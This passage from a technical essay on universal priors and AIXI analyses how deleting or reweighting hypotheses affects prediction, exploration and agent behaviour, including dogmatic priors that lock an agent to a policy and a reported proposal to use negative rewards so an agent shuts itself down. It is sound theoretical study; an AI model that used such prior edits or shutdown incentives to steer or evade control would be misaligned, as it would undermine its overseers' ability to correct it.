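A finite divergence also guarantees merging, since D(P‖Q) would be infinite if P gave positive probability to an event with probability zero under Q. But merging can also happen when the divergence is infinite. Suppose the data are n zeros followed by ones forever, where Q gives n the probability 2^(−n) and P gives it a probability proportional to 1/n². After the first 1, P and Q both predict only ones, so Q merges with P. But by then Q's log loss exceeds P's by about n bits, and the average of n under P is infinite, so the divergence is infinite too.

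A small total variation distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for merging. The two people with the coin start at a distance of 0.99 and still merge. After a deletion, the edited prior can start very close to the original and still have some chance of never merging with it.

Priors that are far apart by all four measures may still make the same yes-or-no predictions. Leike gives the example of two coins that land 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 1/4. A predictor that must name the likelier bit always predicts 0, whichever coin it assumes, so the two predictors make the same mistakes.

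### What a deletion does to each measure

Let A be the set of hypotheses to delete, and let w be its share of the total weight, after scaling all the weights to add up to one. Write ξ_A for the mixture over A alone, with its weights rescaled in the same way. The original prior is then an average of the part that stays and the part that goes:

ξ = (1 − w)·ξ′ + w·ξ_A, so ξ′ = (ξ − w·ξ_A) / (1 − w).

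Since w·ξ_A(x) is never negative, ξ′(x) is at most ξ(x)/(1 − w). The deletion therefore saves at most −log(1 − w) bits on any data. The divergence D(ξ′‖ξ) is an average of such savings, so it has the same upper bound.

For any event E,

ξ′(E) − ξ(E) = w·( ξ′(E) − ξ_A(E) ).

The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance is at most w. The distance can be much smaller if A resembles what remains. For example, if a mixture contains every hypothesis twice with equal weights, deleting one copy of each removes half the weight but changes no forecast.

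D(ξ‖ξ′) has no such limit. However small w is, it is infinite if the deleted hypotheses gave positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under all the remaining ones.

Of all the ways to delete A, rescaling the remaining weights in proportion gives the smallest divergence of the new weights from the old. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing scanned text in databases, proves this for probability distributions over strings. That smallest divergence is exactly −log of the probability kept. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) proves that no other rule achieves this minimum.

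In the toy mixture, the weights scaled up to sum to 1 are 8/15 for Z (all zeros), 4/15 for the alternating hypothesis, 2/15 for F (a fair coin) and 1/15 for S (ten zeros, then ones for ever). Deleting S removes a weight of w = 1/15, so it saves at most log₂(15/14), or about 0.1 bits. The new weights diverge from the original ones by 0.100 bits if S's share is spread over the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, and by 0.117 bits if it all goes to F.

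The next table compares three edits to S. The first divides its weight by 2^10. The second deletes S from a mixture that also contains C = ½S + ½F with weight 1/64, so S keeps a little weight through C. The third deletes S from a mixture in which no other hypothesis includes it. Each column compares the edited mixture with its own original.

| | S cut by 2^10 | S deleted, C present | S deleted, no C |
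|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.067 |
| Most the edit can save, in bits | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| D(ξ′‖ξ), in bits | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| D(ξ‖ξ′), in bits | 0.57 | 0.14 | Infinite |
| Most the edit can cost, in bits | 9.90 | 3.07 | No limit |
| Probability under ξ that the two priors merge | 1 | 1 | 14/15 |

Total variation distance barely distinguishes the three edits, and D(ξ′‖ξ) is small for all of them. Only D(ξ‖ξ′), the worst-case loss and merging show that the last edit can stop the mixture from learning. To judge whether an edited prior can still learn, it is therefore better to check how well ξ′ dominates ξ than how little probability the edit moved.

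Deleting a single distribution from a universal prior resembles the case in the middle column, because the result is still universal. Each prior therefore dominates the other, and the two merge with probability 1 under either. But w does not determine the constant for the loss, which depends on how much weight the remaining hypotheses still give to the deleted one.

### A limited gain and an unlimited cost

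Deleting half of the total weight saves at most one bit on any data, and deleting a thousandth of it saves at most 0.0014 bits. These limits apply to the whole sequence, however long it is. The gain is so small because deleting A only frees the probability that ξ assigned to it, which was small to begin with.

The expected loss, D_n(ξ‖ξ′), has no such limit. With S deleted and no C, the edited toy mixture loses another bit at every step of S's sequence. The original prior gives that sequence a probability of 1/15, so under that prior each new observation adds about 1/15 of a bit to the expected loss. The total is about 6.5 bits after 100 observations and 66.5 bits after 1,000.

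The two divergences measure the expected effect of the same deletion under different beliefs. Someone who believes ξ′ expects the deletion to reduce total log loss by about 0.1 bits, while someone who believes ξ expects it to increase that loss by infinitely many bits. Even someone who agrees with the deletion should therefore expect it to improve prediction very little. If A has little weight, a good reason to delete it has to be something other than better prediction, such as the computation it requires or the behaviour of an agent that relies on the prior.

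This argument assumes that w is small. If A holds 99.9% of the weight and is wrong, deleting it saves up to 10 bits, about as many as a severe cut to the true hypothesis's weight would lose. The argument also assumes that A is false. The formula gives the largest possible saving, and if A predicts the data better than the remaining hypotheses do, deleting it makes the predictions worse.

### Disagreement after the data arrive

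A total variation distance of 1/15 limits how much the two toy priors can disagree before any data arrive. But after ten zeros, the probability that the next bit is 1 is 0.111 under the original prior and 0.00012 under the edited one, which is more than 900 times smaller.

What limits the disagreement now is the posterior weight of A, meaning its share of the total weight once Bayes' rule has taken account of the data x:

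w_x = w·ξ_A(x) / ξ(x).

Given the same data, the original prior's forecast is still an average of the other two:

ξ(E given x) = (1 − w_x)·ξ′(E given x) + w_x·ξ_A(E given x).

This is the earlier formula with w_x in place of w. The probabilities that the two priors assign to any event can therefore differ by at most w_x, and they differ by nearly that much if one of ξ_A and ξ′ gives the event a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0. After ten zeros, S has a posterior weight of 0.111 and assigns probability 1 to the next bit being a 1, while the rest of the mixture assigns that a probability close to 0.

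| Data so far | Posterior weight of S | Probability of a 1 next, original | Probability of a 1 next, S deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| Nine zeros | 0.111 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Ten zeros | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.00012 |
| Ten zeros, then a 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Eleven zeros | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |

In this mixture, the posterior weight of S equals the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the whole future, because S's sequence has probability zero under every other hypothesis. After nine zeros, the two priors assign almost the same probabilities to the next bit, but the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.111.

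Such a hidden disagreement can last arbitrarily long. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, compares the hypotheses "ones for ever" and "n ones, then zeros for ever". Both predict the same first n symbols, and n can be any number. Similarly, if S predicted a million zeros before its ones, the two toy priors would give nearly identical forecasts until the millionth zero and then diverge. A long record of matching forecasts therefore does not show that a deletion was harmless.

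Large disagreements occur only on data that is unlikely under the original prior. Since ξ_A(x) is at most 1, the posterior weight w_x is at most w/ξ(x), which is far above w only when ξ(x) is small. The original toy prior gives ten zeros a probability of 0.6, so the limit is (1/15)/0.6, or 0.111, and S reaches it.

The average posterior weight of A is also limited. If we weight each string x of n bits by its probability ξ(x), the average is the sum of w·ξ_A(x), which is w when ξ_A is a true measure. So someone who believes ξ expects A to have the same weight after the next bit as it has now, and expects the disagreement caused by the deletion to be at most w at any given time.

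For edits in general, the average distance between the two priors can rise above its starting value after an observation. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible cases. One prior assigns them equal probabilities, and the other moves all of case 1's probability to case 5, so the distance is 0.2. An observation then reveals only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last three. The expected distance is now 0.3 when calculated with the first prior's probabilities and 0.233 when calculated with the second's. A further observation that reveals the case brings the distance to zero.

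### The chance that the deleted hypotheses would have taken over

The posterior weight averages w at each moment but can still become large at some moment, and an endless sequence has infinitely many chances for this to happen. A theorem by the French mathematician Jean Ville limits the probability that it ever does.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the theorem through betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money, bets at fair odds and can never go into debt. Ville showed in 1939 that the gambler's chance of ever reaching α units is at most 1/α, whatever the betting strategy.

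Here the original prior ξ sets the odds, and the gambler bets as if ξ_A were the truth. After data x, the gambler has ξ_A(x)/ξ(x) units. The posterior weight of A is w times this amount, so it reaches one half only if the gambler's money grows to 1/(2w) units. By Ville's inequality, the probability under ξ that this ever happens is at most 2w.

A short proof of the general inequality in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, stops the process when it first crosses the threshold. For strings, the same idea needs only addition. Take every string x on which the posterior weight of A reaches one half for the first time. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under ξ add up to the chance that the weight ever gets there. On each of them, w·ξ_A(x) is at least half of ξ(x), so

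ξ(x) ≤ 2w·ξ_A(x).

The probabilities ξ_A(x) of these strings add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 2w. If the threshold is h instead of one half, the bound is w/h.

In the toy mixture, the limit for S is 2/15, or 0.133. The posterior weight of S first reaches one half when a 1 follows ten zeros, which has probability 0.067 under the original prior. The limit is about twice that probability because the weight jumps from 0.111 to 0.999 instead of stopping at one half. Ramdas and colleagues say this overshoot is the main reason the inequality is loose when data come in separate steps, but they consider it minor in practice.

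If A has a weight of one in a million, the original prior ξ gives a probability of at most two in a million to A ever holding half the weight. Until A does, the two priors' probabilities for any event differ by at most one half. Someone who trusts ξ could therefore delete A and be nearly sure of avoiding larger differences, but they would still expect a large loss if A did reach half the weight.

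Conversely, someone who trusts ξ′ can use Ville's inequality to bound how often keeping A would have misled a learner using the original prior. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the inequality to posterior odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's posterior weight to another's. The odds of A against the rest start at w/(1 − w), and under ξ′ the probability that they ever become even is at most w/(1 − w). For S this limit is 1/14, or 0.071. The actual probability of such a false alarm is only 0.00007, because the fair coin would have to produce ten zeros and a 1.

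### Why the bound depends on trusting the prior

The probability 2w is calculated under ξ, the same prior that assigns A the weight w. If the data in fact follow S, the posterior weight of S is certain to pass one half at the eleventh bit. The bound of 0.133 is still correct, because ξ assigns this sequence of events a probability of only 1/15.

The bound cannot reassure anyone who worries that ξ gave A too little weight. Someone who thinks S deserves a weight of 0.3, and otherwise agrees with the toy mixture, gives a probability of 0.3 that the original prior will come to favor S, which is more than twice the bound. If the original weight of S had been one in a million, the bound would have been two in a million, but this person's probability would still have been about 0.3, because enough ones in S's sequence would overcome even that small weight.

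The same limitation applies to A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to bound the probability that a test crosses the threshold for declaring "no difference" when there is one. The bound holds when averaged over the prior distribution of differences, so the probability can exceed it for a particular difference, especially a small one.

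The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins has a similar restriction. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only what a forecaster believes about future agreement. After a deletion, that belief depends on the forecaster's prior. Someone who adopts ξ′ is certain that the two priors will merge, because every event that is possible under ξ′ is also possible under ξ. Someone who keeps ξ is guaranteed only to give merging a probability of at least 1 − w, because the data might come from A.

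The regret bound holds on every sequence, whichever prior one believes, but deletion can remove this guarantee for the hypotheses in A. Ville's inequality then shows only that a large loss is improbable according to ξ, so relying on it requires trusting ξ. Any other probability would also require trusting some prior, and nobody can check a prior from outside all of them.

For universal priors, the bound also depends on the choice of machine. One machine may give a hypothesis a weight of 2^(−100), which makes the bound 2^(−99), while another may give the same hypothesis a weight of 1/4, which makes the bound 1/2. Each bound is correct for its own prior, and the theory of universal priors provides no basis for choosing between them.

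## Agents that act on an edited prior

The predictors described so far receive the same data whatever they forecast, but an agent's forecasts affect its actions, which determine the data it receives next. An edit that adds only a few bits to a predictor's log loss can therefore change an agent's behaviour permanently.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts. At each step t, the agent takes an action from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and percepts.

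An environment ν gives a probability to each series of percepts, given the agent's actions. Later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. AIXI's prior ξ is built like the universal prior for sequences, as a mixture over all lower semicomputable environments. To compare policies, AIXI multiplies the reward at each future step k by a discount γ_k. The discounts have a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. At step t, the value of a policy π in an environment ν is

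V_ν(π) = the expected sum of γ_k·r_k over all steps k ≥ t, divided by the sum of those γ_k.

The division keeps values between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this makes it optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with the universal prior's weights. Another agent may do better in a particular environment.

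### Why a bad weight can last for ever

Leike and Hutter note that as AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1. Its estimates for other actions need not converge, because it never sees where those actions lead. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward later, and *From AGI to ASI* points out that it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

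Suppose an agent can either wait or press a button. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A single press fixes all rewards from then on, at 1 under hypothesis G and at 0 under hypothesis B. If G has weight 0.6 and B has weight 0.4, pressing has an expected reward of 0.6 per step, so the agent presses. If the weights are swapped, the expected reward falls to 0.4, so the agent waits. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards for waiting, so their weights never change, and the agent waits forever even if G is true.

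The swap divides the weight of G by 1.5, which adds at most 0.6 bits to a predictor's total log loss over any data. If G is true, the swap makes the agent lose half of the reward it could have had at every step.

There is a limit on the harm from a small deletion, at least by the standards of the original prior. Suppose someone deletes environments with a total weight of w, when all the weights add up to one. Values are averages over environments, so

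V_ξ(π) = (1 − w)·V_ξ′(π) + w·V_A(π),

where ξ′ is the edited mixture and V_A(π) is the average value of π in the deleted environments. The edited agent maximizes V_ξ′. Another policy can only beat it under ξ through the last term, and can gain at most w there. Someone who trusts ξ therefore expects the deletion to reduce the agent's value by at most w.

The guarantee covers only the average loss, and the loss in a deleted environment can be much larger. If B has weight 0.6 and is deleted, the agent presses the button. Under the original weights, this lowers the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.4. If B is true, the agent's value falls from 0.5 to 0, and it cannot undo the press whatever it later observes.

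### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show that reweighting alone can tie AIXI to almost any policy. Choose a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ, and a small number ε. Then define an environment ν as follows. As long as the agent's actions agree with π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that departs from π, the reward is zero for ever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell". The dogmatic prior is

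ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ,

which is universal by the mixing lemma.

ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares of the total weight at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, ν, which predicts hell after any deviation, keeps about 99% of the weight for as long as the agent obeys.

Next, compare the two options at some point in the history. If the agent continues with π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards, so the value is V_ξ(π). If it deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so

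value of deviating ≤ (1/(1 + ε))·0 + (ε/(1 + ε))·1 < ε.

Whenever V_ξ(π) is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one. With ε = 0.01, deviating is worth at most 0.0099, so the agent keeps to π as long as it expects π to earn more than about a hundredth of the maximum reward.

This edit barely affects a passive predictor. Since ξ′ gives every series of percepts at least 0.005 times the probability ξ gives it, the total extra log loss is at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, on any data. If the recorded actions follow π, the extra loss is only about one bit, which comes from weight the construction leaves unassigned. Halving ε makes the agent twice as hard to dislodge from π but adds only one bit to the predictor's bound.

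The policy π can be poor. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. On a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average.

An agent that cares only about the next reward still learns to predict bits, because a threat about later rewards does not affect it. Leike and Hutter also mention that Bayesian agents learn to act optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes, as long as they look further and further ahead. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and no mistake is permanent.

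Requiring the universal machine behind a prior to be easy to translate to and from some ordinary machine would not exclude all dogmatic priors. The dogmatic machine can run the ordinary one after a prefix of only 7 bits when ε = 0.01. Translating the other way takes a description of π, which can be very short if π is something like "do nothing". Leike and Hutter add that such a rule also leaves open which machine counts as ordinary.

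### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which all policies are equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. If the two possible actions are 0 and 1, the machine that defines this prior first reads m coin flips, one for each step. It then runs an ordinary universal machine, but at each step where the flip was 1, it passes on the opposite of the agent's action.

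With m = 2, if an agent chooses 0 and then 1, the environment receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, with probability 1/4 each. It would receive the same four pairs with the same probabilities if the agent chose 1 and then 1. The percepts in the first m steps therefore do not depend on what the agent does, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

This edit is far more severe for a predictor than the dogmatic prior. It makes every program m bits longer, so the bound on extra log loss is m bits, or one bit for every step of the agent's lifetime. The edit is also fragile, because the ties disappear if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

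### Intelligence scores that depend on the prior

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. A policy's score is its starting value in the universal mixture, V_ξ(π). AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the test use the same prior.

AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could if its prior differs from the one used in the test. Leike and Hutter prove this by finding a computable policy whose score is close to the minimum, then using a dogmatic prior to make AIXI follow it. One can also leave AIXI unchanged and change the test, by putting nearly all of the test's weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every policy that starts differently scores close to 1. On another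 test, doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because whenever a rival policy would act differently, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 after the rival's.

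These existence proofs use contrived machines, so they do not show that an AIXI built on a familiar programming language would behave dogmatically. But they rule out, for agents, an invariance theorem like the one that limits how much the choice of machine affects predictors. AIXI's remaining optimality is relative to its prior, so editing the prior also changes the standard by which the agent counts as optimal.

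### Exploration and its price

Extra exploration can overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds exploration to a Bayesian agent. In every computable environment, and for any universal machine, the average gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not have this property.

Another method, Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, explain that this randomness makes the agent explore enough to learn to act optimally. In the button example with weight 0.4 on G, the agent has a 0.4 probability of pressing after the first draw. If it draws B, it waits and learns nothing, so it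 has the same chance of pressing after the next draw, and eventually it presses.

If G is true, Thompson sampling ends the needless waiting. If B is true, the agent gets zero reward forever. Both cases count as successes under the definition of long-run optimality, because even if B is true, no policy could earn more than zero after the press. Leike and Hutter object to such standards partly because an agent can meet them by walking into a trap. They also object that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

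Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents also change the goal. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe these agents as exploring because they seek surprise. In the button example, such an agent would press the button whatever the reward, because it can learn nothing by waiting. Its behaviour therefore doesn't show how an agent should pursue the original rewards.

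The difficulty seems unavoidable where mistakes can be permanent, because an agent must either test every possibility, including the fatal ones, or rely on its prior for those it leaves untested.

### Missing probability as death

Like the universal prior for sequences, ξ can assign the possible next percepts a total probability below one, because some environments may stop producing percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying, because AIXI cannot choose another action until it receives a new percept.

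They prove that for an agent that maximizes value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is zero forever. The zero follows from adding up rewards only for the percepts that arrive, so nobody has to specify it.

Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's preferences unchanged, but here it can reverse them. If all rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death, because death is worth zero and every alternative is worth more. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable enough. They also warn that an agent trying to destroy itself would be dangerous.

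An example from Wyeth and Hutter can be used to compare several treatments of the missing probability. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is taken there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. Always taking action 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3, because the discount and the chance of survival both halve at every step. An agent that knows this environment therefore takes action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent takes action 2 instead.

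Solomonoff's normalization has a similar effect. It removes the risk of ending from the calculation, so action 2 is worth 2. Normalization does not harm a predictor's regret bounds, but it leads the agent to take a one-in-two risk of ending at every step as though there were no risk.

Wyeth and Hutter propose another reading, which treats the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. They use imprecise probability, which represents ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Here the set contains every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected value over the set is highest, and the Choquet integral gives that lowest value.

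In the example, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Always taking action 2 therefore yields at least 1 per step, plus another 1 at each step while the environment lasts, for a total of 1 + 1/3.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
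| Death, worth zero | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Death, worth zero, with 3 subtracted from every reward | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| Worst case over all continuations | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case reading gives exactly the same values as the death reading when the lowest possible reward is zero. The worst-case reading also removes the odd dependence on the reward range. If every reward falls by 3, the lowest expected value of every policy also falls by 3, so their ranking doesn't change.

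Neither reading is clearly correct. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The worst-case reading has a computational advantage, because a program can approximate the worst-case value from below for a broad class of goals. If some rewards are negative, a program generally cannot do this for the usual value that treats the missing probability as a chance of death.

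An agent that must learn about its environment can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a normalized version, which is identical except that the agent always survives. Every dangerous step the agent survives is evidence for the normalized version. If the risk is 10% per step and the two start with equal weights, the risky environment's share of their combined weight falls from 50% to 11% after 20 steps. AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on its actual path goes to zero, however dangerous the environment is.

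AIXI does not learn that the risks it avoids are safe. If one action is safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal. Martin and colleagues say that AIXI learns it will live for ever, but not necessarily that it would survive whatever it did.

### Why AIXI has no hypothesis for its equals

Even with an unedited prior, AIXI's mixture leaves out environments that contain a second AIXI, because AIXI is not computable and such environments are not lower semicomputable. The usual guarantee of accurate prediction therefore doesn't apply, as may also happen after a deletion, though AIXI might still predict the other agent well.

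In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied this problem for players who repeat a known game forever. They showed that the players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each one gives positive prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition called a grain of truth, and always plays a best response to its beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

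This theorem requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein describe a small one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, the best response is also in the class. But if one adds tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

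*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing response does not solve the problem. Adding the first player's strategy to the second player's list of hypotheses changes the second player's beliefs and may change its best response. That new response may be missing from the first player's list, and adding it there may change the first player's response again. The hypothesis class therefore has to contain all these responses from the start.

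Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a class using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does machine T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may also consult the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent paradoxes. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes would make it always output 0, and a definite no would make it always output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle flips a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the rule permits a random answer.

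The oracle can also assign a stalled machine's missing probability to 0 or 1, which turns every semimeasure into a measure. Leike and colleagues consider the class of all environments that a machine with access to the oracle can generate. This class includes a mixture that dominates all of its members, as well as environments that contain agents acting on such a mixture.

An agent can use the oracle to choose optimally between two actions, α and β, with values V(α) and V(β). One can build a machine that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and the agent asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal.

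Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is computable in the limit. Their program builds a table of answers and backtracks whenever it cannot extend the table consistently. Because the oracle may randomize its answers, it provides less information than an oracle for the halting problem would.

### A grain of truth is not enough

A dogmatic prior can keep agents from reaching an equilibrium even when it includes the right hypotheses. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which two agents each show one side of a coin. The first agent wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Neither agent knows at the start that they are playing this game.

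The first agent repeats α, α, β and wins two thirds of the rounds. The second always plays α and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing policy, the first by always playing α and the second by repeating β, β, α. But with suitable dogmatic priors, each keeps its policy. Both priors give positive weight to the truth, and both agents learn to forecast their own rewards correctly without ever finding out what would happen if they played differently.

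If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown game. This equilibrium only covers the histories that occur. The agents may respond badly to a move that nobody has made before, since they have had no chance to learn about it.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 solution focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and so left Kalai and Lehrer's original problem without a fully correct statement or proof. They supply both, and show that ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over the reflective class converge to an approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game. This is consistent with the dogmatic example, because players who know the rules cannot expect hell after an unfamiliar move.

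In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues extended the approach to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis now describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so an agent's own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of one agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each may reason that the other will make the same choice, and therefore cooperate. A simplicity prior favours hypotheses in which both players run the same program, because describing two copies of one program takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated programs.

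They show that reflective oracles work for these agents too, and introduce an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. Its mixture is over machines that can consult an oracle, and that oracle answers questions about the mixture's own forecasts, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign the missing probability of stalled machines arbitrarily. But all agents must share one prior, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. Agents therefore cannot plan exactly over an infinite future, although they can plan further ahead as time goes on.

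The dogmatic problem still arises in this setting. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment with several agents and any deterministic policies, the agents can hold beliefs that make their policies optimal and that their observations never contradict. They also construct a case in which agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead fail to converge to the best response to their own beliefs. They suggest adapting Thompson sampling to agents that predict themselves, but leave that to future work.

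## Editing a prior and staying calibrated

A prior represents what someone believes before seeing the data, so editing it changes those beliefs. The Bayesian rule for changing beliefs is to condition on evidence. Deleting a hypothesis has exactly the same form as conditioning, but there may be no evidence to justify it.

### Deletion as conditioning

Conditioning on a proposition sets the probability of everything it rules out to zero and rescales the rest. Let A be a set of hypotheses with a share w of the total weight. Deleting A and conditioning on "every hypothesis in A is false" both give zero weight to everything in A and multiply every other weight by 1/(1 − w).

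In the toy mixture, the hypothesis S (ten zeros, then ones forever) has 1/15 of the weight. Someone who learns that S is false redistributes that weight among the other hypotheses in proportion to their own weights. Someone who deletes S without evidence makes the same change, and so reasons as if they had learned that S is false.

The change can also cost money. Before the deletion, 1/15 of a unit is a fair price for a ticket that pays one unit if the data follow S's sequence. After it, the ticket seems worthless, so an owner who paid that price will give it away and lose 1/15 of a unit, whatever the data turn out to be. However, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, report that the philosopher Colin Howson answered the worry about inconsistent probabilities over time with "so what?" For Howson, the logic of belief governs probabilities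 held at the same time, and a new prior starts a new calculation.

Reweighting can be read as conditioning too. Dividing the weight of S by 1,024 has the same effect as an observation that is 1,024 times as probable under every other hypothesis as under S. This is equivalent to 10 bits of evidence against S. Deleting S is equivalent to an observation to which S assigns probability zero.

Declaring a hypothesis μ false under a universal prior may rule out less than it seems to, because other hypotheses still contain μ as a component. The denial has a lasting effect on prediction only if the remaining hypotheses cannot compensate for the loss of μ.

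### Which starting points are allowed

Subjective Bayesians, in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, require only that a prior be coherent, which means that it must not treat as fair any combination of bets that is certain to lose. This rules out very little. In a comment printed with Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person is coherent, though they will probably soon be wrong. On this view, both the original prior and the edited one are permissible starting points, and the only possible objection is to switching from one to the other.

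Defenders of regularity also forbid assigning a probability of zero to anything possible. Dawid traces this requirement to Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, who in 1955 proposed that one should also refuse any bet that might lose and can never win. Dennis Lindley named the ban on zero probabilities Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken.

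Nobody can obey the rule literally when the data are an infinite sequence. At most 15 sequences can each have a probability above 1/16, at most 1,023 can each have one above 1/1,024, and so on, so almost all of the uncountably many sequences must have probability zero. Dawid's version exempts events that one can safely ignore, such as a dart landing on one exact point. A universal prior obeys a version of the rule for computable hypotheses, and it still does after reweighting. Restricting the class to a few fast programs breaks the rule unless one can safely ignore the excluded hypotheses.

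Others defend the universal prior as objective, which would make any edit a departure from the right answer. Neth tests this claim with two sequences that match those of Z and S. In Python, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations, the second program is shorter, and someone using that machine may expect a 1 after ten zeros. Both machines are universal, so an objectivist can object to an edit that destroys universality, but needs a further argument for preferring one machine before objecting to a reweighting.

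### Dawid's theorem

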